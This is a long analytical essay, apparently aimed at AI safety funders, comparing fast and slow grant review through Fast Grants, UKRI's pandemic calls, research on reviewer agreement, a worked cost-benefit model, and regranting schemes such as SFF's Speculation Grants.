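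This is weak evidence. The funder surveyed its own grantees, who had reason to answer favorably if they were grateful or hoped for another grant. The other two thirds of grantees may have had less to report. Above all, respondents had to guess what would have happened without the grant, and a scientist who stopped looking for money in April 2020 can't know what other funders would have offered by August.

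The thousands of scientists the founders refused would have made a much better comparison. Many of them had strong projects and applied in the same week. If the founders had asked 200 of them whether and when their work went ahead anyway, they could have reasonably estimated what a Fast Grant changed. If most of the refused projects had found money by the autumn, the 64% would look far too high.

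The founders don't rely on the 64% figure themselves. They think it quite possible that most grantees would have raised the money eventually, and their best judgment is that the program brought some quite important work forward by "perhaps six months". That fits an informal poll Cowen described to Inside Philanthropy, in which applicants expected money from other funders in six months, or four if they were lucky. On this reading, Fast Grants helped by removing the wait for funding. The founders also say they did not change the timeline for vaccines, the most important part of the response.

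A Yale team funded by Fast Grants showed that saliva tests for the virus worked as well as the deep nasal swabs that were running short, and its test received emergency approval from US regulators in August 2020. The team had failed to get timely money from Yale itself, which has an endowment of over $30 billion. Fast Grants also paid several labs to sequence virus samples, and the founders say this helped raise US surveillance sequencing about sixfold around the start of 2021. They counted about 356 papers that acknowledged the program. The funder picked these examples from over 260 grants, and the founders concede that many of the others led nowhere.

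The drug trials went worse. Fast Grants funded a number of trials of existing medicines, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. The quick funding decision did little for those projects because the funder didn't control the approvals that delayed them.

### The critics

Shahar Avin, a philosopher at Cambridge, thought the demand for the program and the survey results pointed to a lot of untapped potential for research. But he told *Nature* that it was still an important open question whether the projects' results matched those of ordinarily funded projects in quality and impact. The founders' survey can't settle this, because grantees reported whether their work happened and how soon, and nobody in the survey compared its quality with that of other work. The count of papers doesn't help much either without a similar group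 of papers for comparison.

Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, defended the slow funders. They are spending taxpayers' money, she said, so they have a much lower tolerance for failure and choose more rigorous and conservative review. This explains much of the difference in speed, but public funders can also move quickly. The US National Science Foundation has made rapid grants of up to $200,000 since 1990 by skipping review by outside experts.

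Other scientists worried more about the donors than about speed. David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University who interviews scientists, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some of them saw the new money from technology donors as an extension of the industry's taste for disruption, often combined with ignorance of how different fields work. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, welcomed the experiments but complained that most efforts to improve science rest on good intentions, without good evidence that they worked. Both were discussing a wave of projects that included Fast Grants, and Nosek's center had received a Fast Grant. His complaint still applies to the program, because comparing grantees with rejected applicants would have taken few resources.

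The most specific objection is that a reviewer with five minutes to read an application may rely on the university's name, which puts less established scientists at a disadvantage. The founders say they gave no formal weight to institutions and had expected to fund good work outside the most prestigious ones. But a large share of the grants went to the top twenty, including Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and the University of California, San Francisco. Reviewers may have relied on famous names, or these universities may employ many of the best virologists. Hiding the universities' names from half of the reviewers would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

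### Britain's emergency funding kept full review

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder, opened its largest COVID-19 call on March 31, 2020, a week before Fast Grants opened. UKRI also promised to be quick, and its main pandemic calls drew almost the same number of applications as Fast Grants. But it kept full scientific review, so its experience gives some idea of what happens when a funder tries to speed up a thorough process.

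| | Fast Grants | UKRI's main COVID-19 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 6,000 | 6,363 |
| Grants | over 260 (about 4%) | 653 (about 10%) |
| Promised decision time | 48 hours, later 14 days | 2 weeks, later 6 weeks |
| Reported decision time | 2 to 5 days at first, later up to 14 days | at most about 40% within 6 weeks; over a third took more than 10 weeks |
| Review | at least three of 20 reviewers for funded applications | outside reviewers, a panel, or both |

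The British figures come from a consultancy that UKRI hired. Kolarz, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Process review of UKRI’s research and innovation response to COVID-19*, could not get decision times from UKRI's records because staff had run the early calls by email and spreadsheet. UKRI's grant software couldn't handle a new call across all its research councils at short notice. The reviewers instead asked grantees when they had applied and when they had heard back. About a quarter of the pandemic grantees had waited roughly four months, which is about how long UKRI normally takes. The dates are approximate and cover only successful applicants. The reviewers didn't contact rejected applicants because the application process hadn't asked for their consent (UKRI, 2022).

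Finding reviewers slowed UKRI down. Staff normally ask four or five experts to get three reviews, but in 2020 they sometimes had to ask 20 or 30. Experts were overloaded, and many had conflicts of interest because people in their field were applying for the same money. Fast Grants had a standing team of reviewers, so it didn't have to search for them each time. Its reviewers were also mostly early-career, so fewer of them may have been running labs that wanted a grant.

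UKRI also sent around three quarters of applications to full review, although staff thought many of them were plainly unfundable. One of its councils rejected about 4% of applications before review, and another council rejected 31%. Requests for £10,000 and £1 million went through much the same process. Many of the staff who did this work described exhaustion and burnout.

The worst delay came from waiting for more funding, not from review. The largest call spent its initial £50 million. On July 23 UKRI had a case ready for moving another £177 million of its own budget into the response. The Treasury approved it 67 days later, on September 28, and released £120 million. Research council staff estimated that well over 100 applications that had passed review were stuck in the meantime. Both programs ran out of money within months of opening, and well-reviewed applicants to both had to wait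 for more.

On quality, a second study, *Impact evaluation of UKRI's R&I funding response to COVID-19* (Kolarz, Rosemberg and colleagues, 2023), found that papers from the British emergency grants averaged 69 citations. The average was 31 for all UKRI-funded COVID-19 papers and 25 for all British-funded ones. Without the emergency papers, the UKRI average falls to about 22, roughly a third of the average for the emergency grants.

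That is a good result for UKRI, but it is weak evidence about the effect of speed. The emergency program included very large studies such as the RECOVERY trial, which showed that a cheap steroid saves lives, and a few papers of that kind can raise the average considerably. Almost all the grants in the evaluation's case studies also built on earlier UKRI investment in research centers and networks. And because UKRI kept full review, its citations can't be used to judge how well a four-minute reading works.

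About a quarter of the grantees surveyed for the evaluation said the wait for a decision was a major challenge to getting their intended results, and about a quarter said the same of the gap between the decision and the start of the grant. Even so, 70% thought they had reached results faster than in earlier projects.

Rushed applications also caused problems. Germany's national research funder told the process reviewers that proposals in its rapid scheme were weaker than usual, partly because applicants had little time to write them. A Dutch health funder found that several quickly chosen projects had to be replanned after they started. Fast Grants avoided some of these problems by funding only projects that had already begun.

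Public funders elsewhere also skipped outside review during the pandemic, but mostly for small grants. The limits were $200,000 at the US National Science Foundation, 100,000 Canadian dollars in a Canadian program and €50,000 in a Dutch one, which launched its call and chose its projects in two weeks. UKRI didn't add a similar scheme until January 2021, for projects of up to £80,000 that began with a one-page outline. Fast Grants awarded up to $500,000 after a light review, well above the amounts at which these public funders wanted more scrutiny.

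Kolarz, Vingre and colleagues (2023) calculated in the annex to the impact evaluation that five institutions received about 42% of the British emergency money, compared with 27% for the top five in the years before the pandemic. Large consortia probably account for much of the increase, because the number of grants was no more concentrated than usual. Still, UKRI's money became more concentrated under full review, so Fast Grants' long list of grantees at top universities isn't strong evidence that hasty reading favored famous institutions.

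### What carries over to new AI safety projects

An AI safety funder could use almost the same review method. It would recruit readers before opening applications, keep the form short, give every application one quick reading, and save second and third readings for those with a chance of being funded. It would then fund a project when one or two readers strongly want it.

The calculation would be different for AI safety funders, which have accepted a much larger share of applicants than Fast Grants did. At the LTFF's peak of 878 applications a year, with about 37% accepted, spending three minutes on each first reading and another 30 on each of the roughly 325 grants would take about 206 hours a year, or four hours a week for the whole fund. Its managers were already working far more than that, so reading time alone can't explain the backlog. Fast Grants could simply refuse middling applications,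 but a funder that accepts more than a third of its applicants has to judge many of them, and quick readings are least reliable for those cases.

The eligibility rule is harder to copy. Fast Grants accepted only established scientists whose projects were under way, while new AI safety projects often have no track record and no work to show yet. A funder could choose other facts that are quick to check, such as a completed training program or a reference from someone it trusts. Such requirements would speed up review but exclude some of the founders who have the fewest other sources of funding.

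The biggest difference between Fast Grants and funding for new AI safety projects is that Fast Grants could rely on universities. Before a scientist applied, a university had vetted and hired that person, provided a lab and insurance, and set up an office that could receive a grant and account for it. Ethics boards and safety officers then checked the work before it began. The founders of Fast Grants found those bodies maddeningly slow, but they could approve a drug trial after a few minutes' reading partly because others would examine it later. Two people who want to start an AI safety organization usually have none of this support, so the funder or a fiscal sponsor has to do the due diligence from scratch and also judge whether the plan could hurt anyone. A funder could still approve their grant within 48 hours, but the money may arrive much later.

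Most scientists Fast Grants turned down still had a job and could apply to the NIH. An AI safety founder living on savings may give up the project after one refusal, so a funder that decides quickly should worry more about the good applicants it turns down. It could let people reapply after a few weeks, or send borderline cases to a slower review instead of refusing them.

The speed depended partly on the pandemic. Scientists were willing to review quickly because people were dying, and UKRI's staff thought reviewers would not have accepted such deadlines in normal times. Fast Grants needed 20 to 40 hours from each reviewer, most of it probably in short bursts. A program that takes applications all year would have to pay its reviewers or replace them regularly. On the other hand, Ginther's point about taxpayers hardly applies, since private donors provide most of the money for new AI safety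 projects and can choose to accept more failures.

Cowen told Piper that 5 or 10% of scientific grantmaking should work like this, or maybe more. In AI safety, the model best suits applicants who most resemble Fast Grants scientists, such as a professor with a lab who needs $50,000 of computing time next month for an experiment already running.

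## How much review a grant is worth

Most people who want to start an AI safety project are harder to judge than a professor with an experiment already running, and their funder has to decide how much longer to spend reviewing them. Further review catches bad projects, but it also leads evaluators to reject some good ones, delays the rest of them, and takes time the evaluators could spend on something else. A funder can estimate each of these effects, and even rough estimates show when a longer review is worthwhile.

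### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder receives applications for $50,000 grants. Half the projects are good and half are bad. A good project is worth $150,000 and a bad one is worth nothing.

If the funder pays for every project at once, the average project produces $75,000 and costs $50,000, so the funder gains $25,000 per application.

Suppose the funder reviews each application for three months instead. The review rejects 60% of the bad projects and 20% of the good ones, and it costs $1,000 of evaluators' time per application. The good projects it funds lose 15% of their value because they start late. Out of 100 applications, the funder pays for 40 good projects and 20 bad ones. The good projects produce $5.1 million of value, the grants cost $3 million and the reviews cost $100,000. That leaves $2 million, or $20,000 per application. This is $5,000 less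 per application than if the funder had funded everybody, even though the review rejected 30 of the 50 bad projects.

Review saved $15,000 per application by catching bad projects, but refusing good ones cost $10,000, the delay cost $9,000, and the evaluators cost $1,000. Without the delay loss, the same review would yield $29,000 and be better than funding immediately. Review and immediate funding break even when the delay reduces a good project's value by about 6.7%.

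Delay can also make founders give up. The funder then keeps its $50,000, so it can tolerate slightly more of this kind of loss. If the wait does no other damage, the review breaks even when one good founder in ten gives up during the three months. That rate seems plausible for people living on savings.

In general, the gain from reviewing instead of funding at once is

(1 − *p*) · *s* · (*C* + *H*) − *p* · *r* · (*V* − *C*) − *p* · (1 − *r*) · *d* · *V* − *k*

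where *p* is the share of good projects, *s* the share of bad ones the review stops, *r* the share of good ones it refuses, *C* the size of the grant, *V* the value of a good project, *H* the harm a bad project does, *d* the share of value lost to delay, and *k* the cost of the review. The table changes a few of these at a time. Both money columns give the average net value per application.

| Change to the example | Fund at once | Review for three months |
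|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Delay does no damage | $25,000 | $29,000 |
| Each bad project does $50,000 of harm | $0 | $10,000 |
| 70% of projects are good | $55,000 | $36,400 |
| The grant and the project's value are a tenth as large | $2,500 | $1,100 |
| Both are ten times as large, and a $10,000 review catches 80% of bad projects and refuses 10% of good ones | $250,000 | $288,750 |

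The review becomes worth its delay once a bad project would do about $16,700 of damage, which is only a third of the grant.

The share of good projects matters almost as much. Once more than about 58% of applications are good, this review does more harm than good even if it takes no time, because the evaluators reject too many good projects in order to catch the bad ones. A funder that only receives applications from people its friends recommend may already be above that threshold.

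Grant size affects the decision less than one might expect. If everything in the example grows tenfold except the $1,000 review, funding immediately is still the better choice. A large grant justifies more review mainly because it can justify the cost of a better one. The $10,000 review in the last row gains almost $39,000 on a $500,000 grant but would lose about $5,000 on a $50,000 grant. For grants below $10,000, even the $1,000 review loses money, with or without a delay.

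The example also assumes that a dollar saved is worth a dollar. It can be worth more to a funder with more applicants than money, because the money saved by refusing one project can fund another. On a fixed budget of $1 million, funding every application immediately pays for 20 projects that produce $1.5 million of value. With review, each application costs $31,000 on average, so the same budget covers about 32 applications and produces about $1.65 million of value, despite the delay. Review is the better choice when a saved dollar would produce more than about $1.26 of value elsewhere. Fast Grants could fund only 4% of its applicants, so it had to be selective even though it reviewed applications quickly.

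Fast decisions suit grants that are small, reversible and time-sensitive, while grants that are large or could do harm warrant more review. A grant is reversible if the funder can stop paying when the project goes badly and nothing the project has done is hard to undo. Many grants for new AI safety projects are reversible in this sense. A $15,000 workshop on a fixed date clearly suits a quick decision, whereas a $2 million organization that plans to publish attacks on AI systems clearly needs a slower one. The right speed is less clear for a $100,000 grant to two founders with an ordinary research plan, and depends on how well evaluators can tell good projects from bad.

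### The harm a safety grant can do

The most obvious danger is hazardous information, meaning details that help somebody do damage, such as a way to make a virus more infectious or to strip the safeguards from an AI model. The funder can't take such information back after a grantee publishes it. In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example from his first grant round, which distributed about $1.5 million. One evaluator liked a proposal because it would let people do many cool things with viruses, but another pointed out that bioterrorism was one of those things.

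Safety research can also advance AI capabilities. For example, a method that makes models follow long instructions more reliably makes them easier to control but also more commercially valuable, which may speed up the development the researchers are worried about. A training program may end up supplying engineers to the companies its organizers hoped to restrain. Evaluators disagree about how much of this counts as harm, since some think good safety research requires working on the most capable systems.

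A project can also damage the field's standing. If a new group sends officials a report full of exaggerated claims, they may be less willing to meet the next group. Even a good organization can take attention from a better one. Alexander reports in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* that some grantmakers had funded a lobbying group that looked excellent from the outside, but worried that it did more harm than good by drawing attention away from potentially more effective organizations.

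The worked example is too simple because it assumes that only bad projects do harm. A competent team will probably do more damage with hazardous research than an incompetent one. An evaluator who looks only for talent and a sound plan could therefore give the most dangerous application the highest score, and a longer review by the same criteria wouldn't help.

A separate check for harm can be much cheaper than a full review. Suppose one bad project in ten does $500,000 of harm and the others do none, so the average harm per bad project is still $50,000. A short check costs $100, causes no delay, stops half of the dangerous projects and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones. If the funder immediately funds everything that passes, it gains about $12,650 per application, compared with $10,000 from the three-month review. The check would match the review if it stopped only about 40% of the dangerous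 projects. These numbers are invented too, and the two evaluators of the virus proposal show that people can miss a danger completely. But the check can be as simple as a question on the form and a second reader for anything that involves biology, cyberattacks or dangerous capabilities. It is needed more when more funders decide independently, because a dangerous project can get funded if any one of them makes a mistake.

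### How far reviewers agree

In the example, the review caught 60% of bad projects and refused 20% of good ones. If project quality and reviewers' scores both follow bell curves, those rates require a correlation of about 0.6 between them. To study whether real reviewers could be that accurate, researchers have mostly given several reviewers the same application and compared their scores.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian research funders, and its method was fixed before the analysis was run. It defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, rather than from who read them or when. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that an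 application typically received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, the level researchers usually call "good".

A score can't correlate with true quality by more than the square root of its reliability. At the largest of the four funders, a single review had a reliability of 0.23, so its correlation with quality could be at most 0.48, which is too low for the example. The average of three reviews has a reliability of about 0.47 and a maximum correlation of 0.69. Three reviews could be as accurate as the example requires, but only if the agreement between them comes almost entirely from real quality and not from shared prejudice.

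Reading an application in depth made little difference. Reviewers assigned to do this disagreed only about 6% less than ordinary panel members. Specialists in the applicant's subject disagreed about 15% more, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about or funders sent them the most difficult proposals. Training reviewers to use the same standards probably wouldn't help much either, since consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that some disagreement is useful, because people with different knowledge find different flaws. Their data come from research proposals, and reviewers might agree more or less about two founders with a plan for an organization.

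For a funder with limited hours, the Norwegian results support using several short, independent readings instead of one long one. Going from one reader to three roughly doubles the score's reliability, and the readers can work on the same day.

Panel meetings add time to grant review and may do little to improve it. Carnes and Pier (2017) ran simulated NIH panels and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement among members of the same panel was 0.67, but agreement between different panels was −0.05. The members had persuaded each other, but another panel would have reached a different conclusion. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), from the same research program, concluded that the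 outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) summarizes an older experiment on how much a competition's result depends on which pair of reviewers an applicant happens to get. Even the proposal ranked first would have fallen below the funding line in 9% to 35% of cases.

Some studies are more encouraging. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who judged applications to a large European Union program. But reviewers can give similar scores because most of the proposals are good. One Norwegian funder had the smallest disagreements of the four and also the lowest reliability, since nearly all its applications received similar scores. Reliability can be higher when proposals vary more in quality. *An experimental study of simulated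 grant peer review* describes seven earlier studies with reliabilities from 0.00 to 0.50, several of which used only top applications, and notes that an analysis of the full range of applications found about 0.6. Reviewers seem to be better at separating weak proposals from strong ones than at ranking the strong ones.

Alexander's grant round suggests that the choice of evaluator matters a great deal. His five biology evaluators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.55, while his own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. The sample is tiny, and three proposals got the highest possible rating from one evaluator and the lowest from another. Still, a quick review by someone who knows the subject is probably worth more than a month of thought by someone who doesn't.

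### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers could agree and still be wrong, so other researchers have compared scores with what the funded projects later produced, with mixed results. In an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer later patents and 19% fewer high-impact papers, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 of these grants with scores in the best 20% and found that the scores barely separated productive grants from unproductive ones. Outside the top 2%, scores did essentially nothing to predict productivity.

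In the reanalysis, a more productive grant had a better score than a less productive one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for the review in the worked example is 70%. A review at the 54% level might reject 40% of bad projects and 32% of good ones. In the example, this would lose $6,000 per application, not including the delay or the evaluators' time.

Smaller studies disagree as well. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) followed a biology program that funded 227 of 2,063 applications and found a moderate correlation between review scores and later citations. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders*, an evaluation of 117 Hungarian research groups, found almost none. A review of 105 studies, which *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* also summarizes,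 concluded that grant review predicts later performance only weakly, if at all, and that its best-documented effect is to disadvantage innovative proposals.

These comparisons don't measure how many bad projects the reviewers kept out, which is what a funder most needs to know. Rejected projects mostly never happen, so researchers can only compare funded projects with each other. Lindner and Nakamura, who both worked for the NIH office that organizes its reviews, explained in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) why this isn't a fair test. Funded applications have a narrow range of scores, and the few with worse scores are funded for special reasons and aren't typical. The NIH also negotiates with applicants to fix problems that reviewers found, so the project that goes ahead may be better than the one they scored. Reviewers could therefore be excellent at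 rejecting hopeless proposals even if a study of grantees showed no sign of that skill.

This objection seems right, so the evidence can't show whether a 60% catch rate is realistic. It does suggest that a funder can save time by using a short review to remove plainly weak applications, since another month spent ranking the good ones is unlikely to help much.

The bias against innovative work could lose a lot of value if a few projects produce most of it. Suppose that among ten good projects in the example, one is worth $1.05 million and nine are worth $50,000 each, which keeps the average at $150,000. If the evaluators refuse two of the ten and have a 50% chance of refusing the exceptional one, the review yields $14,000 per application instead of $29,000, even without any delay. The error rate is still 20%, but the evaluators are now more likely to refuse the most valuable project than the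 others. Fast Grants' rule of funding whatever one or two reviewers strongly wanted may have prevented some of this loss.

### What applying and reviewing cost

The $1,000 in the worked example covers only the evaluators. At established research funders, applicants bear most of the cost. In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12,617 applicants, reviewers and panel members about four schemes at two British research councils. They used university salaries to value the time people reported, and estimated the cost at £24,445 per application. Applicants bore 89% of this, reviewers 7% and panel members 4%.

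The average applicant asked for about £849,000, so the cost was roughly 3% of the request. Only 23% of applications succeeded, so the cost of all applications, including the failed ones, was about 13% of the money awarded. The median person spent 15 days preparing an application, and the median lead applicant spent 25. Only 11% of those surveyed answered, and people who resented the process may have been more likely to reply. But the estimate leaves out the funders' own staff. Earlier studies with different methods found similar figures, including 13% for Britain's research councils in 2006 and 14% for applicants' time alone at an Australian funder. An estimate for one New Zealand fund was higher, at 20–35%.

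A funder that considers only its own costs will therefore tend to ask for too much. If the $1,000 in the example were 11% of the total cost, as it was in Britain, the whole review would cost about $9,000 and be a worse choice than funding immediately, even if it caused no delay.

The burden of applying is greatest, relative to grant size, for small grants. If an application takes 20 hours, an hour is worth $50, and one applicant in four succeeds, applicants do $4,000 of unpaid work for every grant awarded. That is 8% of a $50,000 grant and 0.4% of a $1 million one. With BlueDot's 15-minute form, they would do about $50 of work per grant at the same hourly rate and success rate.

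Some of this time is useful to applicants. In earlier studies, applicants reported that writing a proposal helped them refine their ideas and find collaborators. A founder who has never written a budget may also benefit from writing one. An official British review in 2022 recommended asking for more information only as an applicant's chances improve, as Open Philanthropy did with its 300-word expressions of interest.

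### What became of quickly judged grants

Alexander received 656 applications in his first round, and people told him to answer within a month or two, so he couldn't examine any of them at length. One year after his second round and three years after his first, he published the outcomes of 73 grants from the two rounds, which cost about $3 million in total.

The results vary widely. A $20,000 grant helped start the forecasting company Manifold, whose founders went on to create Manifund. Another paid for an exploratory lobbying project in Australia that became Good Ancestors, which later gave evidence on AI safety to the Australian Senate. One team that had planned software for checking drug trials switched to AI safety research. Two grantees returned the money. Seventeen of the 73 grantees sent no update this time. Many of those have a public record, but Alexander could find no trace of two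 of the projects.

Some of his conclusions support quick judgments. In almost every case where he liked an idea but doubted it would lead anywhere, he now thinks the doubt was correct and he should have taken it more seriously. Applicants who wrote clearly also tended to do well. If this is right, a careful reader can get much of the useful information from an application in one sitting, and the hard part is acting on that information.

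Catching other mistakes took a different kind of reader rather than a longer review. The biology evaluators recommended one project after checking its science. A friend who invested in startups then asked why the team needed new money when a well-known incubator had already backed it, and noticed that an impressive executive had disappeared from the team's recent reports. The biologists might never have asked about the funding, even with more weeks to review the project.

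Reviewers who read applications quickly are also tempted to rely on reputation. Alexander was impressed by a project that had the Harvard geneticist George Church as an adviser, until he saw several more with the same adviser and learned that Church finds it hard to say no. Each funder who endorses a project may have relied on the one before, so an applicant with three backers may have had only one real review. Yet Alexander found, to his disappointment, that grantees with conventional credentials usually did better than small startups without them, though Manifold was one of the exceptions.

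Quick review also produced refusals that a longer review might have avoided. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander announced 42 grants from 654 applications and apologized to people whose ideas he had liked but couldn't evaluate well enough to feel comfortable supporting. A funder that reads quickly may refuse whatever it can't understand in the time available, which will often be the most technical or unusual work, so it doesn't necessarily take more risks.

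These updates are better evidence than most grant programs publish, because they include failures and Alexander's mistakes. But he was judging his own choices, largely from grantees' accounts. Neither the updates nor the Fast Grants survey covered rejected applicants, so they can't show how many good projects the programs missed.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare the results of fast and slow AI safety grants. Even for ordinary science, Pollitt and colleagues knew of no systematic work on whether review directs money to the best research, apart from studies that count publications and citations. Those counts would miss much of what a new AI safety organization is meant to do, such as train people or inform officials.

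Nobody can say with confidence what share of bad safety projects a three-month review stops, how many good ones it refuses, or how many founders give up while they wait. The size and frequency of the harm from bad projects are even less certain, and they can reverse the answer to whether a long review is worthwhile. A funder is guessing at these numbers if it claims that its slow process is careful or that its fast one has no downside.

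A large program could measure some of them. It could randomly assign middling applications to a quick decision or a long review. A year later, people who don't know which process each application went through or whether it was funded would judge every project, including the refused ones. In the worked example, half of the projects funded at once are good, compared with two thirds of those funded after review. Detecting that difference would take about 130 grants in each group. BlueDot has made more than 1,300 Rapid Grants, so it has the volume for such a test, though testing small grants would provide little evidence about rare and serious harm.

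## Letting one person decide

A funder can also decide faster, without reading less, by requiring fewer people to agree. For several of the quickest AI safety grants above a few thousand dollars, one person approves the project alone, and staff then do basic checks and send the money.

Letting one person decide saves time mainly by reducing waiting. Suppose a grant needs five evaluators, and each has an 80% chance of reviewing it in a given week. The chance that all five review it that week is only about a third, and they still have to meet and settle their disagreements. A single evaluator would have an 80% chance of reviewing it that week and wouldn't need anyone else's agreement.

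The person deciding also often knows the applicant. Someone who has supervised a researcher for six months has little need for references or a work sample. Regrantors can even offer money to people who haven't applied, which Manifund (2025) counts among the main advantages of its program.

One person can still spend hours on a decision. Manifund would like its regrantors to spend at least five hours a month, or 60 hours a year, talking to grantees and writing up grants. A regrantor who splits $100,000 into four grants then has about 15 hours for each, though some of that time goes to people they turn down. Fast Grants' reviewers, by comparison, averaged a few minutes per application.

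When 40 people can each approve a grant alone, none of them has to refuse a proposal, so applicants may find that nobody feels responsible for answering them. A committee, by contrast, eventually has to refuse the proposals it doesn't fund.

### From the FTX Future Fund to $10,000 microgrants

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, brought regranting to the field on a large scale in 2022. It gave budgets to more than a hundred regrantors, and reported in a June update that they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Its own staff had made 25, worth $73 million. The average was about $185,000 for regrantors and $2.9 million for staff.

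FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised. People whose grants had been approved but not paid had to find another funder or drop their plans. FTX also later sued a grantee that had been paid, Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind Lightcone Commons. The regrantors hadn't caused any of this, but their grantees learned that they couldn't rely on a quick approval until the money arrived.

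Manifund began its own regranting program in 2023. It publishes its regrantors' names, the projects and the reasons for each grant, whereas the Future Fund had kept its regrantors' names private. Manifund had raised $2.25 million for 2025 when it announced its first ten regrantors for that year, most of whom worked at AI safety organizations or AI companies. Each got at least $100,000, which Manifund expected them to spend mainly in grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

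In 2023 Lightspeed Grants combined a grant round with decisions by individuals. It promised urgent applicants a response within 14 days. It let SFF's Speculators, who approve Speculation Grants, pay from their existing budgets. It planned to raise or lower those budgets after their choices had been judged in the round. The round gave out about $10 million. Habryka's team didn't repeat it, partly because they couldn't find enough money and partly because of the lawsuit.

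JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in the same year. The fund pools money from several donors and has raised more than $30 million, but it has only about one full-time employee and so little capacity for committees. It makes some of its grants through Manifund, including 28 in the first ten months of 2026 that averaged about $99,000.

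In 2026, the AI researcher Leo Gao asked Manifund for help with the logistics of making very small grants and launched the program the same day. The first ten grants were $10,000 each, mostly for technical safety work, and Gao asked for ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to back. The program needed little procedure because a mistake would cost $10,000 and Gao had no colleagues to coordinate with.

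### How a Speculation Grant works

SFF has built the most elaborate system for checking a single person's decisions afterward. It has about 40 Speculators, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, for a total of about $20 million. When SFF announced the program on the Effective Altruism Forum, it had about 20 Speculators and $10 million, an average of $500,000 each, so the program has since grown mainly by adding people.

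The applicant submits one full application for both the fast grant and the next round. Any Speculator can then contact the applicant with questions and recommend a grant. Speculators are supposed to tell one another what they decide. Jaan Tallinn supplies all the money. SFF pays nonprofits through its donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which a donor recommends grants, and it pays for-profit companies through a related corporation.

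Months later, the round's evaluators judge the same application. If a grantee has already received *Y* and the round recommends *Z* in total, SFF recommends a further max(0, *Z* − *Y*), so the grantee ends up with the larger of the two amounts. For example, if a grantee has received a $50,000 Speculation Grant and the round recommends $120,000, SFF recommends another $70,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, SFF recommends nothing more, but the grantee keeps the $50,000. In the published results of the round it ran alongside Lightspeed Grants, SFF marked some recommendations as already covered by earlier Speculation Grants.

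For the grantee, the fast grant is therefore a guaranteed minimum. However, SFF warns that a poor evaluation in the round can hurt the reputations of both the grantee and the Speculator.

The Speculator's budget changes too. SFF illustrates this with a hypothetical Speculator, Alice, who starts with $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. She never holds the money; her budget is a spreadsheet entry showing how far SFF plans to follow her non-binding suggestions.

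When SFF pays the $50,000, it makes three entries:

- Alice's budget falls to $150,000.
- SFF will subtract $50,000 from whatever the next round recommends that Tallinn give to the Beta Institute.
- Alice gets an "impact future", a claim on extra budget whose value depends on how the round's evaluators rate the grant.

To settle that claim, SFF combines the evaluators' ratings into a value for every dollar of the grant. The most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round counts as $1, and every other dollar counts as $1 or less, so a $50,000 grant is worth at most $50,000. In the example, Alice's is worth $33,000.

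Tallinn then chooses a total amount to add to the Speculators' budgets, and SFF divides it among them in proportion to the value of their grants. In the example, he chooses three times the grants' combined value, so Alice's share is 3 × $33,000 = $99,000. Her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

### What Speculators gain by doing

Alice's budget grows when she correctly predicts what later evaluators will value. SFF says so openly, and adds that she is free to fund projects they are unlikely to value if she accepts a smaller budget afterward. This gives Speculators a reason to take evaluators' standards seriously, but also a reason to avoid a project whose merits only they can see, unless it can show results before the round, usually within months.

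The total Tallinn chooses determines how strict the test is. With the multiple of three in the example, a Speculator recovers the full $50,000 spent on a grant if evaluators think it was worth about $16,700. Alice could have given $50,000 each to the Beta Institute and a second, worthless project and still finished with $199,000. If Tallinn instead replenished exactly what the Speculators had spent, Alice could gain only by choosing better than her colleagues did on average. If grants were worth an average of 66 cents on the dollar, Alice would get back $50,000 for her $50,000 grant, and a colleague whose $50,000 grant was worth only $10,000 would get back about $15,000.

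Lightcone Commons points out that everyone in nonprofit funding wants to give last, because a donor who lets others pay first has more money left for the causes only they care about. The settlement also helps with this problem by giving speculators a reason to go first, since only the person who made the grant gets the claim.

But the formula doesn't reward Speculators for being quick. A grant made three months before the round settles at the same value as one made two weeks after the application deadline. The early grant also ties up the Speculator's budget for longer, and waiting lets the Speculator see who else has applied, so an urgent applicant has to rely on the Speculator's goodwill. SFF could fix this by adding a small bonus for each week between the grant and the round, at least for applicants who can show they needed the money early.

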